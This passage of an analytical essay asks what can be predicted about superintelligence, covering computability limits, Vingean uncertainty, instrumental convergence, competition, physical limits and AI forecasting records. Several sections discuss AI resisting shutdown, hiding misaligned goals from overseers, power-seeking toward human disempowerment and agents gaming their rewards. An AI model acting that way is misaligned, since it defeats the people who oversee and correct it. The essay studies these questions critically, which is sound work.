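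The proof relies on a result by Alan Turing, who showed that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually finish. Suppose someone had a test that could always tell whether a program will print "yes". They could take any program, make it run without printing anything, and add an instruction at the end to print "yes". The new program would print "yes" only if the original one finishes. The test would therefore show whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

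Rice ruled out a single method that works for all programs. People can still learn a lot about a particular program, as they do with noughts and crosses. If a chess program has to move within three minutes, anyone with a copy can find out its move by running it for three minutes. The theorem covers programs of a few lines as well as the most advanced AI, and a superintelligence trying to analyse arbitrary programs would face the same limit. Brcic and Yampolskiy trace several results in AI safety to Rice's theorem, including the claim that people cannot always recognise in advance that a superintelligence intends harm. They conclude that such theorems rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. A forecast that is right 95 percent of the time is not a guarantee, so the theorem does not rule it out.

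The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do is to run it. Many processes have a shortcut. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a coin that starts with heads showing and turns over every minute. We can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each turn. A cellular automaton is a row of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its neighbours'. The rule may fit on one line, but for some of these systems nobody knows a quicker way to find a later row than to work out each row in turn.

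A process can be irreducible without being intelligent, as with a row of coloured cells. Its large-scale behaviour can also be predictable even when its details are irreducible. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who built simplified versions of irreducible cellular automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour without the small-scale details. Some of these simplified versions were reducible. Similarly, people can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of water without tracking its molecules.

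### Two rational players with a penny each

Agents can also be unpredictable to each other when neither is smarter. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show this with the game of matching pennies. Two players, A and B, show heads or tails at the same moment. If the pennies match, B gives A a prize, and if they don't, A gives B one. When the prize is always a dollar, the rational solution is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Neither can predict the other's next penny, but each knows the other's probabilities, which Foster and Young count as a good prediction.

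They then replace the dollar with different treats. B buys A an ice cream cone if both players show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. When the pennies differ, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Each player knows their own tastes but not the other's. Suppose B has been alternating and seems likely to show tails next. A wants to match, so A will show tails. But if B is good at predicting, she will foresee this and show heads, and A's forecast will be wrong.

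Both players can predict well only if at least one of them is choosing at random. A rational player does this only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose B thinks that A will show heads with probability 0.127. Writing u for the value she places on each outcome, she is indifferent only if

0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake).

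If her tastes could have taken any value within some range, the probability that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. The record of past play allows only finitely many forecasts at each stage, so the probability stays zero however long the game lasts. At least one player is therefore predicting badly in every round.

This argument works for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players who plan ahead. They start with a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and in which every equilibrium requires both players to choose at random among all their possible moves. Each payoff shifts by a small random amount before play begins, and each player learns only their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational and learn about each other only from observed moves. For almost every set of payoffs, with probability one,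 at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rule they use. "Learning to predict" means that the average squared error of the forecasts shrinks to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. In the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young say that the forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

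Foster and Young's result assumes that the players have opposed interests, so each gains by being hard to predict, and that neither can inspect the other's preferences. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players learn to predict one another if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet in games like matching pennies. Foster and Young also proved a weaker form of their result for any game with a finite number of players and moves. If the random changes to the payoffs can be of any size, there is some chance that they will turn the game into one in which prediction fails.

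One simple way to play matching pennies is to assume that the other player will keep showing heads as often as in the past, and choose the best reply. Two players who do this never learn to predict each other, but their average behaviour settles down to the equilibrium frequencies, which an outside observer could predict. Foster and Young's theorem is therefore a bigger problem for a government that hopes to outguess a hostile superintelligence move by move than for an analyst who wants to know how such a contest would usually go.

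### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because it played much better than they did, but they knew it would choose moves that led towards winning. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses this case to explain the term in its title, which means being unsure of a more capable agent's actions but confident of the result they will bring about. As an agent becomes more capable, its next action gets harder to predict and the final result gets easier.

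Suppose that on every turn, Deep Blue's human opponent assigns a probability to each move it could legally make. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which is best, she can give each one 5 percent. Suppose also that another player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities she would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves. In any position, she would make the same forecast for both players' next move, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

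This seems contradictory, because the moves determine the result. It happens because she doesn't know which moves are good. Deep Blue's choices depend on which moves are good, to the extent that its search can identify them, while RandomBlue's depend only on her own opinion. Her list of probabilities for the moves doesn't include this difference. Someone who could work out every consequence of the rules of chess would know how good each move was, so they wouldn't have this problem.

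Suppose a chess player thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a queen sacrifice would win for her opponent. Suppose also that Deep Blue would play it if and only if it wins. She should then give a 10 percent probability to Deep Blue playing it, and RandomBlue, which picks moves at random according to her probabilities, will play it 10 percent of the time. If Deep Blue plays it, she should conclude that the sacrifice wins. If RandomBlue plays it, she learns nothing about the position, and there is still a 90 percent chance that it has thrown away its queen.

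Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by "Bayesian surprise", the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after an event. In this example, Deep Blue's move raises the observer's belief that the sacrifice wins from 10 percent to 100 percent, a surprise of log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. RandomBlue's move does not change that belief, so the surprise is zero. Bayesian surprise therefore distinguishes the two cases, which the probability of the move cannot do because the move was equally unlikely from both players.

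Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. This rule works badly when the gap is large. Yudkowsky imagined watching Kasparov play against a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". In any given position, a weak player would guess the same move for either of them, and so would find their moves about equally surprising. When the weak player calls Kasparov the better of the two, they mean that he will probably win the game. Many possible final positions would prove this prediction wrong.

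Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on the contrast. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With an advantage of 800 points, this is 1 / (1 + 10^(−2)), or about 0.99. Anyone who knows the two ratings can make this forecast without looking at the board. Now suppose that a spectator tries to guess each of the stronger player's 40 moves and has an even chance of being right each time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting them all right is (1/2)^40, or about once in 10^12 games. A spectator who was right 90 percent of the time would still predict a whole game less than 2 percent of the time.

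Part of this gap comes from the level of detail. A chess game can follow an enormous number of paths but has only three possible results, so almost anyone will predict the result better than the moves. But a game against RandomBlue has the same three possible results and the same probabilities for individual moves. To predict who will win, a forecaster has to know how each player chooses its moves.

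### What has to be true for the result to be predictable

People often make the same kind of prediction in everyday life. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn, but can predict that they will reach the airport, and would predict the same if the friend lived in a different part of the city. To predict this, the passenger must believe that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get there, and knows the way.

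A reader objected that this was not very impressive, because a pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine by a path that nobody can calculate. Another reader pointed out that someone who knew the probability of every bounce could work out from those probabilities alone that the ball would reach the bottom. But the probabilities of Kasparov's moves are not enough to show that he will win, as RandomBlue illustrates.

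A third reader compared Kasparov with a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The reader thought this was true of all control systems and saw nothing mysterious in it. This seems right, and it makes the inference more credible, because the inference requires no special theory of superior minds. We can predict the result because the system adjusts its actions to bring that result about.

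The inference works only if the forecaster knows the agent's goal and knows that the agent is superior in the relevant field, and if skill can control the result. Chess meets these conditions unusually well.

The goal matters because skill alone does not determine a result. If programmers told Deep Blue to lose as quickly as possible, it would be just as skilled, but the forecast would be the opposite. Predicting that an agent will achieve its goal, without knowing the goal, is consistent with almost any future. People can sometimes infer a goal from an agent's record. If its past actions have all led to results that share a short description, Arbital suggests that those results may be its goal and that people can expect more of them. Designers may have more direct evidence. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who argue that people may be able to predict the consequences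 of running an agent by inspecting its design. Without a list of its future actions, they would have to show that whatever it does will serve the intended goal. If the final goal is unknown, people may partly make up for this by using instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means.

Evidence that an agent is superior usually has to come from its track record. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, so its programmers could be sure that it would play to win but not that it would win. A new superintelligence would have no track record at that level of ability, and a record in one field may reveal little about another. A novice playing a chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but as Arbital points out, the novice knows that it will not knock the board over.

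A superior agent may have weak spots even within its field. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a blocked chess position in which White's extra pieces are useless and Black can safely move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. People see at once that it is a draw, but Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluated it as clearly winning for White. A forecaster who trusted Stockfish over people because it is generally better at chess would have been wrong about this position.

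The last condition fails where luck or starting resources decide the result. Intelligence doesn't help anyone win a fair lottery, and The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that luck or a small asymmetry would let ordinary people beat a superintelligence at many tasks. In chess, removing pieces creates an asymmetry. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that the chess program AlphaZero has a rating of about 3500 and a grandmaster about 2500. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's expected score against the grandmaster is about 0.997. If a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, playing without a queen would reduce AlphaZero's effective rating to about 1500, making the grandmaster the overwhelming favourite. This conversion is crude, since the value of a pawn depends on who is playing. Skill can overcome smaller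 handicaps. In November 2020 the program Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down.

Chaos also limits prediction. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so most of the initial information soon becomes useless. According to AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, detailed weather simulations are worse after about ten days than guesses based on the historical climate of the same place. But an agent that cannot predict a system far ahead may still be able to control it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and responds quickly. Chaos therefore restricts an agent's long-range plans more than its ability to correct course, provided the agent gets timely information and can act on it.

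### From the chessboard to the world

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to superintelligence and conclude that it would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods. In a page that accompanies the book, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they answer, "In some respects, but not in every respect." They write that they could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17 but could easily predict that it would beat them. They expect that as AI acting in the real world gets smarter, its exact actions will become harder to predict, while it will become easier to predict that it will reach the outcome it was steering toward.

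Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the book's distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls". Hard calls include when superintelligence will arrive, which technical method will produce it and how it might defeat humanity, because small changes in circumstances could change the answers. An easy call is a prediction about the state a system will end up in whatever path it takes, such as a melted ice cube or a lost game against Stockfish. Yudkowsky and Soares think that human extinction is an easy call if companies build superintelligence with current techniques. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, takes the argument seriously but does not share their certainty.

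The ice cube and Stockfish examples give the easy call about superintelligence less support than they seem to. Physicists have watched many ice cubes melt and Stockfish has played many games, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. The call depends on separate claims that a superintelligence will have goals its designers did not intend, that those goals will conflict with human survival, and that it will be capable enough to achieve them. Vingean uncertainty supports only the last claim. It gives people a reason to doubt that they are safe just because they cannot think of how a superintelligence would defeat them, since a weak chess player cannot think of how Stockfish will win either.

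Understanding AI's reviewer, Lee, calls chess "a poor model" for the real world because both players can see the whole board and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Generals and scientists lack much of the information they need, and often have to wait for slow experiments. Chess players also start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. An AI that wanted to take over the world would start with far less money, equipment and people than governments and large companies have. Lee adds that people could ask other AI systems for advice, so the best AI would be competing against people helped by the second-best.

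Lee's objections concern how superior and powerful a superintelligence would be. They do not show that its results would be unpredictable. If he is right that resources and rival AI systems would keep a rogue AI in check, people can predict that it will probably fail. His argument and the book's lead to opposite forecasts about a world that contains superintelligence.

A more basic objection is that nobody has defined what counts as winning for a superintelligence in the real world. In chess, the rules define checkmate, and everyone knows before the game that a chess program plays for it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training produces something close to a goal. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they say they will describe a program like Stockfish as "wanting" to win when it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. In this sense, an AI trained to succeed at difficult tasks in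 the world will come to "want" things there too.

*Chess bots do not have goals* disagrees. Its writer has seen no argument that a program trained to "win" in a narrow field would start trying to win in the real world. A commenter answered that nobody expects this of Stockfish, and that the concern is an AI as relentless in the world as Stockfish is on the chessboard. The writer replied that all AI trains in somewhat narrow fields, since no training environment is as complex as the real world, and that a language model's supposed goal is much less clear than a chess program's.

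This objection is strong against any forecast that depends on knowing an AI's specific goal. Even if training does make an AI pursue something relentlessly, an observer who doesn't know what it is pursuing cannot say what the world will look like once the AI succeeds. The objection is weaker for tasks in which people set the goal and can check the result. OpenAI's staff could correctly judge Navier–Stokes a promising problem for their agents because they knew what would count as success and had just seen the agents solve a similar problem. Nobody has a comparable test or track record for a superintelligence pursuing its own goals in the whole world.

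## What goals, competition and physical law let us predict

Knowing that a superintelligence will get what it wants is of little use to a forecaster who does not know what it wants. Other considerations can help. Some means are useful for nearly any goal, the system's builders will have wanted something from it, and it may have rivals. Whatever its goals, it is also bound by the laws of physics and the theorems of mathematics.

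### Means that serve almost any goal

Suppose three AIs have different final goals, meaning goals they pursue for their own sake. One is to make paperclips, another is to cure cancer and the third is to fetch the coffee. None of the AIs will succeed if someone switches it off first, so each has a reason to keep running. Money, energy, computing power and information would help all three. Each also has a reason to protect its goal from change, because a paperclip maker reprogrammed with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. This pattern is called instrumental convergence, and Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 made the general argument for it. If it holds, we can predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

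The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a gap in this argument. Even if certain means would help most agents, it does not follow that most agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Predictions of catastrophe need a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

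Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, worked out how much of the argument still holds if we know nothing about the agent's final goal. He represents this ignorance by assigning values to the possible outcomes at random, without favouring any outcome. The agent then chooses the option with the highest expected value. In his simplest definition of power, one position gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and something more.

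Survival gives an agent more power in this sense. An agent that survives can do nothing and let events take roughly the course they would have taken had it been destroyed, but it also has other options. Free information also gives an agent more power, since it can always ignore what it learns. An agent with random goals never does worse by choosing the more powerful position, and it may accept some loss or risk to get there.

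Real choices are rarely so simple, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and also reliably predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In a ten-outcome version of the example in his proof, option A lets the agent rule out one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, while the other nine have 1/12 each.

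Suppose the agent values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1. Option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 11/12, so the agent chooses A. If it values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, A is worth 1/9 and B is worth 1/4, so the agent chooses B. To predict the choice, a forecaster has to know whether the agent values most outcomes or only one.

Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, is an exception. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's model would want it, unless getting it required a very large sacrifice or the agent already expected to do very well without it. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting an AI that has a good chance of dominating the world. It is much less useful for predicting an AI among many powerful rivals, where trying to seize power is dangerous and means giving up other things. Tarsney also points out that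 one agent's power need not reduce another's. If some friends all like the same pizza, but each would defer to anyone who suggested a different one, then each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and refuse to defer.

Alexander Turner and colleagues published an earlier theorem in 2021. In one of their examples, an agent can enter either of two rooms or a shutdown state that it can never leave. However rewards are assigned to the states, shuffling them in every possible way produces at least as many versions that favour the room with the most options as versions that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues inferred that agents would tend to resist shutdown, and conjectured that they would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

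Thorstad replies by imagining that the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. With enough states in Dreamland, the same theorem implies that the shuffled rewards tend to favour going there. The designers then have an easy way to make real agents safe, provided those agents would go. But if real agents would realise that Dreamland is only a larger version of shutdown, then counting states is a poor guide to what they will do, including in the original example.

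Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent whose values were shaped by its past by shuffling its rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We can imagine swapping the values he places on these two acts, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Similarly, training may be unlikely to produce dangerous goals even if they greatly outnumber safe ones.

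*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the narrower claim that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction." The same seems roughly true of instrumental convergence in general. If a superintelligence pursues long-term goals consistently, we can expect it to have some reason to keep running and gather resources, but how much it would sacrifice to do so depends on what else it values.

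### The values its makers give it

In 1998, during the exchange about Vinge's singularity, Bostrom had proposed a way to predict those values. People will either create the first superintelligences or become them, so people can influence what the superintelligences value. A superintelligence with very advanced technology could then reshape the world to suit its values. Bostrom therefore suggested asking which values the most influential people are likely to hold when they create it. For each of these values, there is a state of the world that satisfies it as fully as possible. His "track hypothesis" is that events will at some point start moving towards one of these states and continue until they reach it.

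Bostrom was also fairly confident that a superintelligence would colonise space, spreading in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Instrumental convergence supports this prediction, because matter and energy are useful for most purposes. The prediction conflicts with Vinge's suggestion that we see no alien civilisations because they have become too strange for us to interact with. If Bostrom is right, old civilisations with superintelligence should be conspicuous. Astronomers have seen none, which suggests either that nobody has built a superintelligence near enough for its effects to reach us, or that superintelligences do not behave as Bostrom expected.

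Even if the track hypothesis is true, it leaves a great deal open. Someone might know that the future will contain as much pleasure as possible and still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

The larger difficulty is that the makers may not get the values they intend. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He thought unintended values could result only from a serious mistake. Developers now shape an AI system's behaviour mostly through training, where such mistakes are easy to make.

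Thorstad describes several agents that pursued goals their designers did not intend. One was rewarded for having few tomatoes in view that needed water, so it put a bucket over its head. Its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Another agent learned to open chests with keys in an environment full of keys, and learned to pursue the keys themselves. Its reward was correct, but the goal it learned fitted the training environment just as well. People may also fail to notice that a system has the wrong goals, since a system that aimed to disempower them would have good reason not to reveal it.

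Thorstad doubts that errors like these will grow into catastrophes, because the examples mostly come from very simple systems, while language models understand a good deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that the model knew what people consider wrong, but weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do when nobody was asking, since a system could know what people value without sharing those values.

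If training fails, the future may still settle into a state that maximises something, but we can't infer what from the makers' intentions. It could even be park benches. If training works as well as Thorstad expects, those intentions become a fairly good guide, so his criticism of instrumental convergence supports forecasting from the makers' values.

But even successful makers may not want to maximise anything. A company might train its AI to follow its users' lawful instructions, or a government might want citizens to keep deciding things for themselves. Neither has chosen a final state of the world, so the outcome would depend on what people then ask for, which the track hypothesis does not help to predict.

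### Rivals

Bostrom thought that if many independent superintelligences compete, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable, even without knowing their goals. An agent that wastes energy, or spends heavily on things that bring no return, will usually control a shrinking share of resources. In time, most resources will belong to agents that act as if they valued growth, even if few agents cared about it at the start. However, Bostrom suspected that there might not be many independent superintelligences.

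In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers makes a forecast of this kind about Ben Goertzel's proposed "AI Nanny". The nanny would be an AI somewhat more intelligent than people that stops anyone from building another until the risks are better understood. Chalmers expects that it would be much harder to build than an ordinary system of equal intelligence, so by the time somebody finished one, somebody else would have a more intelligent system without the nanny's restrictions. This forecast doesn't require knowing how either system would work. Chalmers allows that an enormous international effort might avoid the problem by removing the competition.

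Competition also affects how people behave before superintelligence arrives. Vinge imagined two states with military programmes, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently. They would spy on each other and take very large risks in the final hours of the race.

Predictions from competition are less reassuring about people's place in such a world. Robin Hanson compares relations between people and machines to those between generations. Older people depend on younger ones who will eventually be more powerful, and they manage this with laws and contracts, by paying the young to keep certain commitments. Chalmers objects that superintelligences might be so much more powerful that people would have too little to offer them, and that the machines might gain little from respecting human law. He cites what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. Whether contracts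 would hold then depends on what the machines value, which forecasters hoped to avoid having to know by reasoning from competition.

A related argument is that superintelligences will need people. In the 1998 exchange, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected that commanding physical power would still require dealing with the rest of humanity. Vinge replied that superhuman minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure. If Vinge was right, their need for people supports predictions about the first years but not much beyond.

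Competition also requires rivals to want the same things. Michael Nielsen suggested that superintelligences might dominate some part of the world that people hardly use, much as humans and bacteria can each be called the dominant species. Vinge liked the comparison and added that the best place for such minds might be the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. He noted that less capable ones might still be stuck on Earth, where we would have to compete with them.

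Selection also takes time. An agent that starts with a large share of the world's resources and can defend them may waste them for centuries without losing its position. If a single superintelligence dominates, nothing forces it to be efficient, and what it does depends only on its values. Competition is therefore most informative in a world of many powers, where Tarsney found instrumental convergence least informative. When one agent can take everything, forecasters can learn most from instrumental convergence and least from competition. They have to predict how many superintelligences there will be before they can know which of the two to rely on.

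### What physics and mathematics rule out

Nielsen gave Vinge examples of unattainable goals from physics and the theory of computation, and some of these limits are firmer than others.

In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Suppose a machine correctly copies each of two different states. Quantum mechanics also allows blends of these states, and when the machine receives a blend, it must produce the same blend of the results it gives for each state alone. The output is then a blend of "two copies of the first" and "two copies of the second", which is different from two copies of the original blend, so the machine has failed. The proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Other limits on superintelligence may likewise follow from existing theories.

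Another of Nielsen's examples was faster-than-light communication. According to special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nobody has observed either, and physicists have strong reasons to think both are impossible. This limit depends on a physical theory being true, so it is less certain than a theorem, but few forecasts about human affairs are as well supported.

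It also gives Bostrom's prediction a numerical limit. However quickly a superintelligence spreads, after fifty years it cannot have affected anything more than fifty light years from where it started. It could not reach the far side of our galaxy for tens of thousands of years.

Nielsen's example from computer science is a problem called "Succinct Circuit Value". A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and one can find its output by working through the gates in turn. In the succinct version, the solver receives only a short description of the circuit, and the circuit may be exponentially larger than that description. Computer scientists can restate any problem solvable in exponential time as a problem about such a circuit. They have also constructed one of those exponential-time problems so that every fast program gets the wrong answer on at least one input. A fast method for succinct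 circuits would solve that problem too, so no such method exists. Nielsen said that the result also covered quantum computers, but in 1998 the proof applied only to ordinary computers that make no random choices.

This theorem is certain, but it doesn't rule out much that people care about. It shows that any method will be slow on some circuits, not that every circuit is hard. *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses this point against writers who argue that steeply rising computing costs will keep AI from becoming very powerful. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Its worst cases appear hopeless for even moderately long lists, but people have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest. An agent can also change the problem, as when someone puts barcodes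 on a warehouse floor so that a robot that sees poorly can manage.

Chalmers makes a similar point about computability theory. If people are equivalent to ordinary computers in what they can compute, then so are mice, apes and Einstein. That category contains an enormous range of intelligence, and nobody has given a reason to think people are near the top of it.

### Systems that nobody can forecast for long

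Chaos makes detailed weather forecasts useless after about ten days, and more intelligence helps surprisingly little. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Instruments a million times more precise would extend it by twenty. AI Impacts adds that quantum mechanics puts a lower limit on the initial error, so even this slow progress must eventually end.

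We can therefore predict that a superintelligence that doesn't control the weather will not be able to forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon two years from now. It may still be able to predict the climate, because the averages of a chaotic system are often stable. In more complicated cases, the averages also shift unpredictably.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence concluded more broadly that limits on prediction fundamentally limit intelligent decisions. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that the limits are real but finds no evidence that people are close to them. In a large forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants were more accurate about events 300 days ahead than the others were about events 100 days ahead. If ordinary people can differ that much, a superintelligence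 could presumably do better still before it reached any limit.

An agent can sometimes control what it cannot forecast, as a thermostat does, but one reader of the AI Impacts argument pointed out that this requires constant attention. If the agent loses contact with a chaotic system, the system soon stops doing what the agent wanted. Other agents that react faster may also cancel its influence.

Chaos in the brain would be at best a weak protection against manipulation. AI Impacts notes that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but whether the whole brain does is an open question. If it does, a superintelligence might be unable to predict exactly how someone will respond, and so be unable to control them precisely for long. Readers objected that human manipulators succeed all the time without that precision. A manipulator usually needs only a likely response and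 can try again if the first attempt fails.

### A limit that turned out not to exist

Many supposed limits on computation are conjectures. Experts believe them because nobody has found a way around them, but that may be a poor guide to what a more capable mind would find. Two such beliefs turned out to be wrong in October 2026.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. After decades of work, researchers had made only slight improvements that left both exponents unchanged. They came to assume that no method could lower either exponent, and they used these two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard.

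Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. When the inputs are whole numbers that are not too large, their methods take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the central algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

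The algorithm is for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry in the product combines a row of one table with a column of the other. Someone who wants only some of the entries can calculate each one separately, which repeats a lot of work, or calculate the whole product, which produces many entries they don't need. Claude found a way to share the work among the wanted entries and skip most of the rest. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026), posted by mid-October, gives a simpler version of the method. One step of that version gets each entry by adding six products from a common pool and subtracting one product of its own. The pool is small compared with the number of entries, so the same products are reused many times.

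The evidence for the two hypotheses had looked good. Researchers had shown that a faster method for a problem about triangles in networks would give faster methods for both 3SUM and shortest paths. Because those two seemed hard, they concluded that the triangle problem was too, and many considered it one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. Claude's algorithm solved a version of it quickly, and the same reasoning then produced faster methods for the others. The hypotheses had seemed to support one another, but they were so closely connected that one discovery refuted several. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with different algebraic formulas, without success.

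Some proved limits still hold. Mathematicians had proved that 3SUM requires about n² steps for programs that use only certain simple comparisons, and that shortest paths requires about n³ steps for programs restricted to certain operations. The new methods avoid these restrictions by turning the original problem into one about counting triangles. A proved limit applies only under the conditions in the proof, and a clever enough agent may be able to avoid those conditions.

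So far, the experts have been wrong by very little. For a list of a million numbers, the difference between n² and n^1.9992 is about 1 percent, even if the new method needs no extra steps. It would halve the number of steps only for a list with far more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Someone who had predicted in September 2026 that no AI would soon make 3SUM much faster in practice would still be right. But no one knows how low the exponent for 3SUM can go. It cannot be less than 1, because any method has to read all n numbers, but no one has ruled out any value between 1 and 1.9992. Karingula and Lovett list several ways the method might be improved.

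Some conjectures survived the new technique, which does not speed up the general problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Many other hardness claims depend on this problem. A forecaster can still reasonably bet that it will remain hard, but should be less confident than a year earlier, and much less confident than when betting that no one will copy unknown quantum states.

### Broad directions and few details

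The four grounds for prediction differ in how easily they can fail and how much they tell us. A forecast based on a theorem is unlikely to fail unless the forecaster has misread the theorem's conditions, but theorems rule out only a few possibilities, most of which no one was planning for. The makers' values could determine almost everything about the future, from what people eat to whether there are people, but one bad training run could ruin a forecast based on them. Instrumental convergence and competition fall in between. Both concern what superintelligences would have reasons to do, and each is weak in the circumstances where the other is strong.

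Combining goals, competition and physical law helps somewhat with prediction. Whatever a superintelligence values, it will probably have a use for more energy, and it will not be able to get that energy from a distance faster than light can travel. If it has rivals, it will probably waste little. These predictions don't help a city council decide whether to build a school, or a worker judge whether a pension will still be worth having. They also don't include dates, except that the speed of light sets the earliest time at which something could happen once the superintelligence exists.

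Superintelligence is only part of the reason for this difficulty. Nielsen was not sure that people could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, and he noted that forecasting them is already very difficult in today's society. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein illustrated the difficulty with an accident of biology. Chance made Hitler, Stalin and Mao boys. With three girls in their place, history would have taken another course, and no forecaster could have said which.

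## How well forecasters have done as AI overtook experts

We can't yet check forecasts about the world after superintelligence, but we can now check enough forecasts about the years in which AI would catch up with experts to see where forecasters go wrong. If a prediction horizon were already close, we would expect large errors in both directions, whereas forecasters could learn to correct a mistake they kept making.

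Forecasters can predict when AI will gain a new ability, what effects that ability will have, or how people will respond. Someone could have known that in 2026 AI would overtake mathematicians at proving theorems without knowing whether universities would hire fewer mathematicians.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of AI progress with what several groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at forecasting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Someone who heard a company leader say "six months" and assumed six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

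Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Todd, who writes about advanced AI, joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own answers and everyone else's. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd predicted that the best AI would solve 32 percent of them by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, a more optimistic forecast than most of the panel made. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast.

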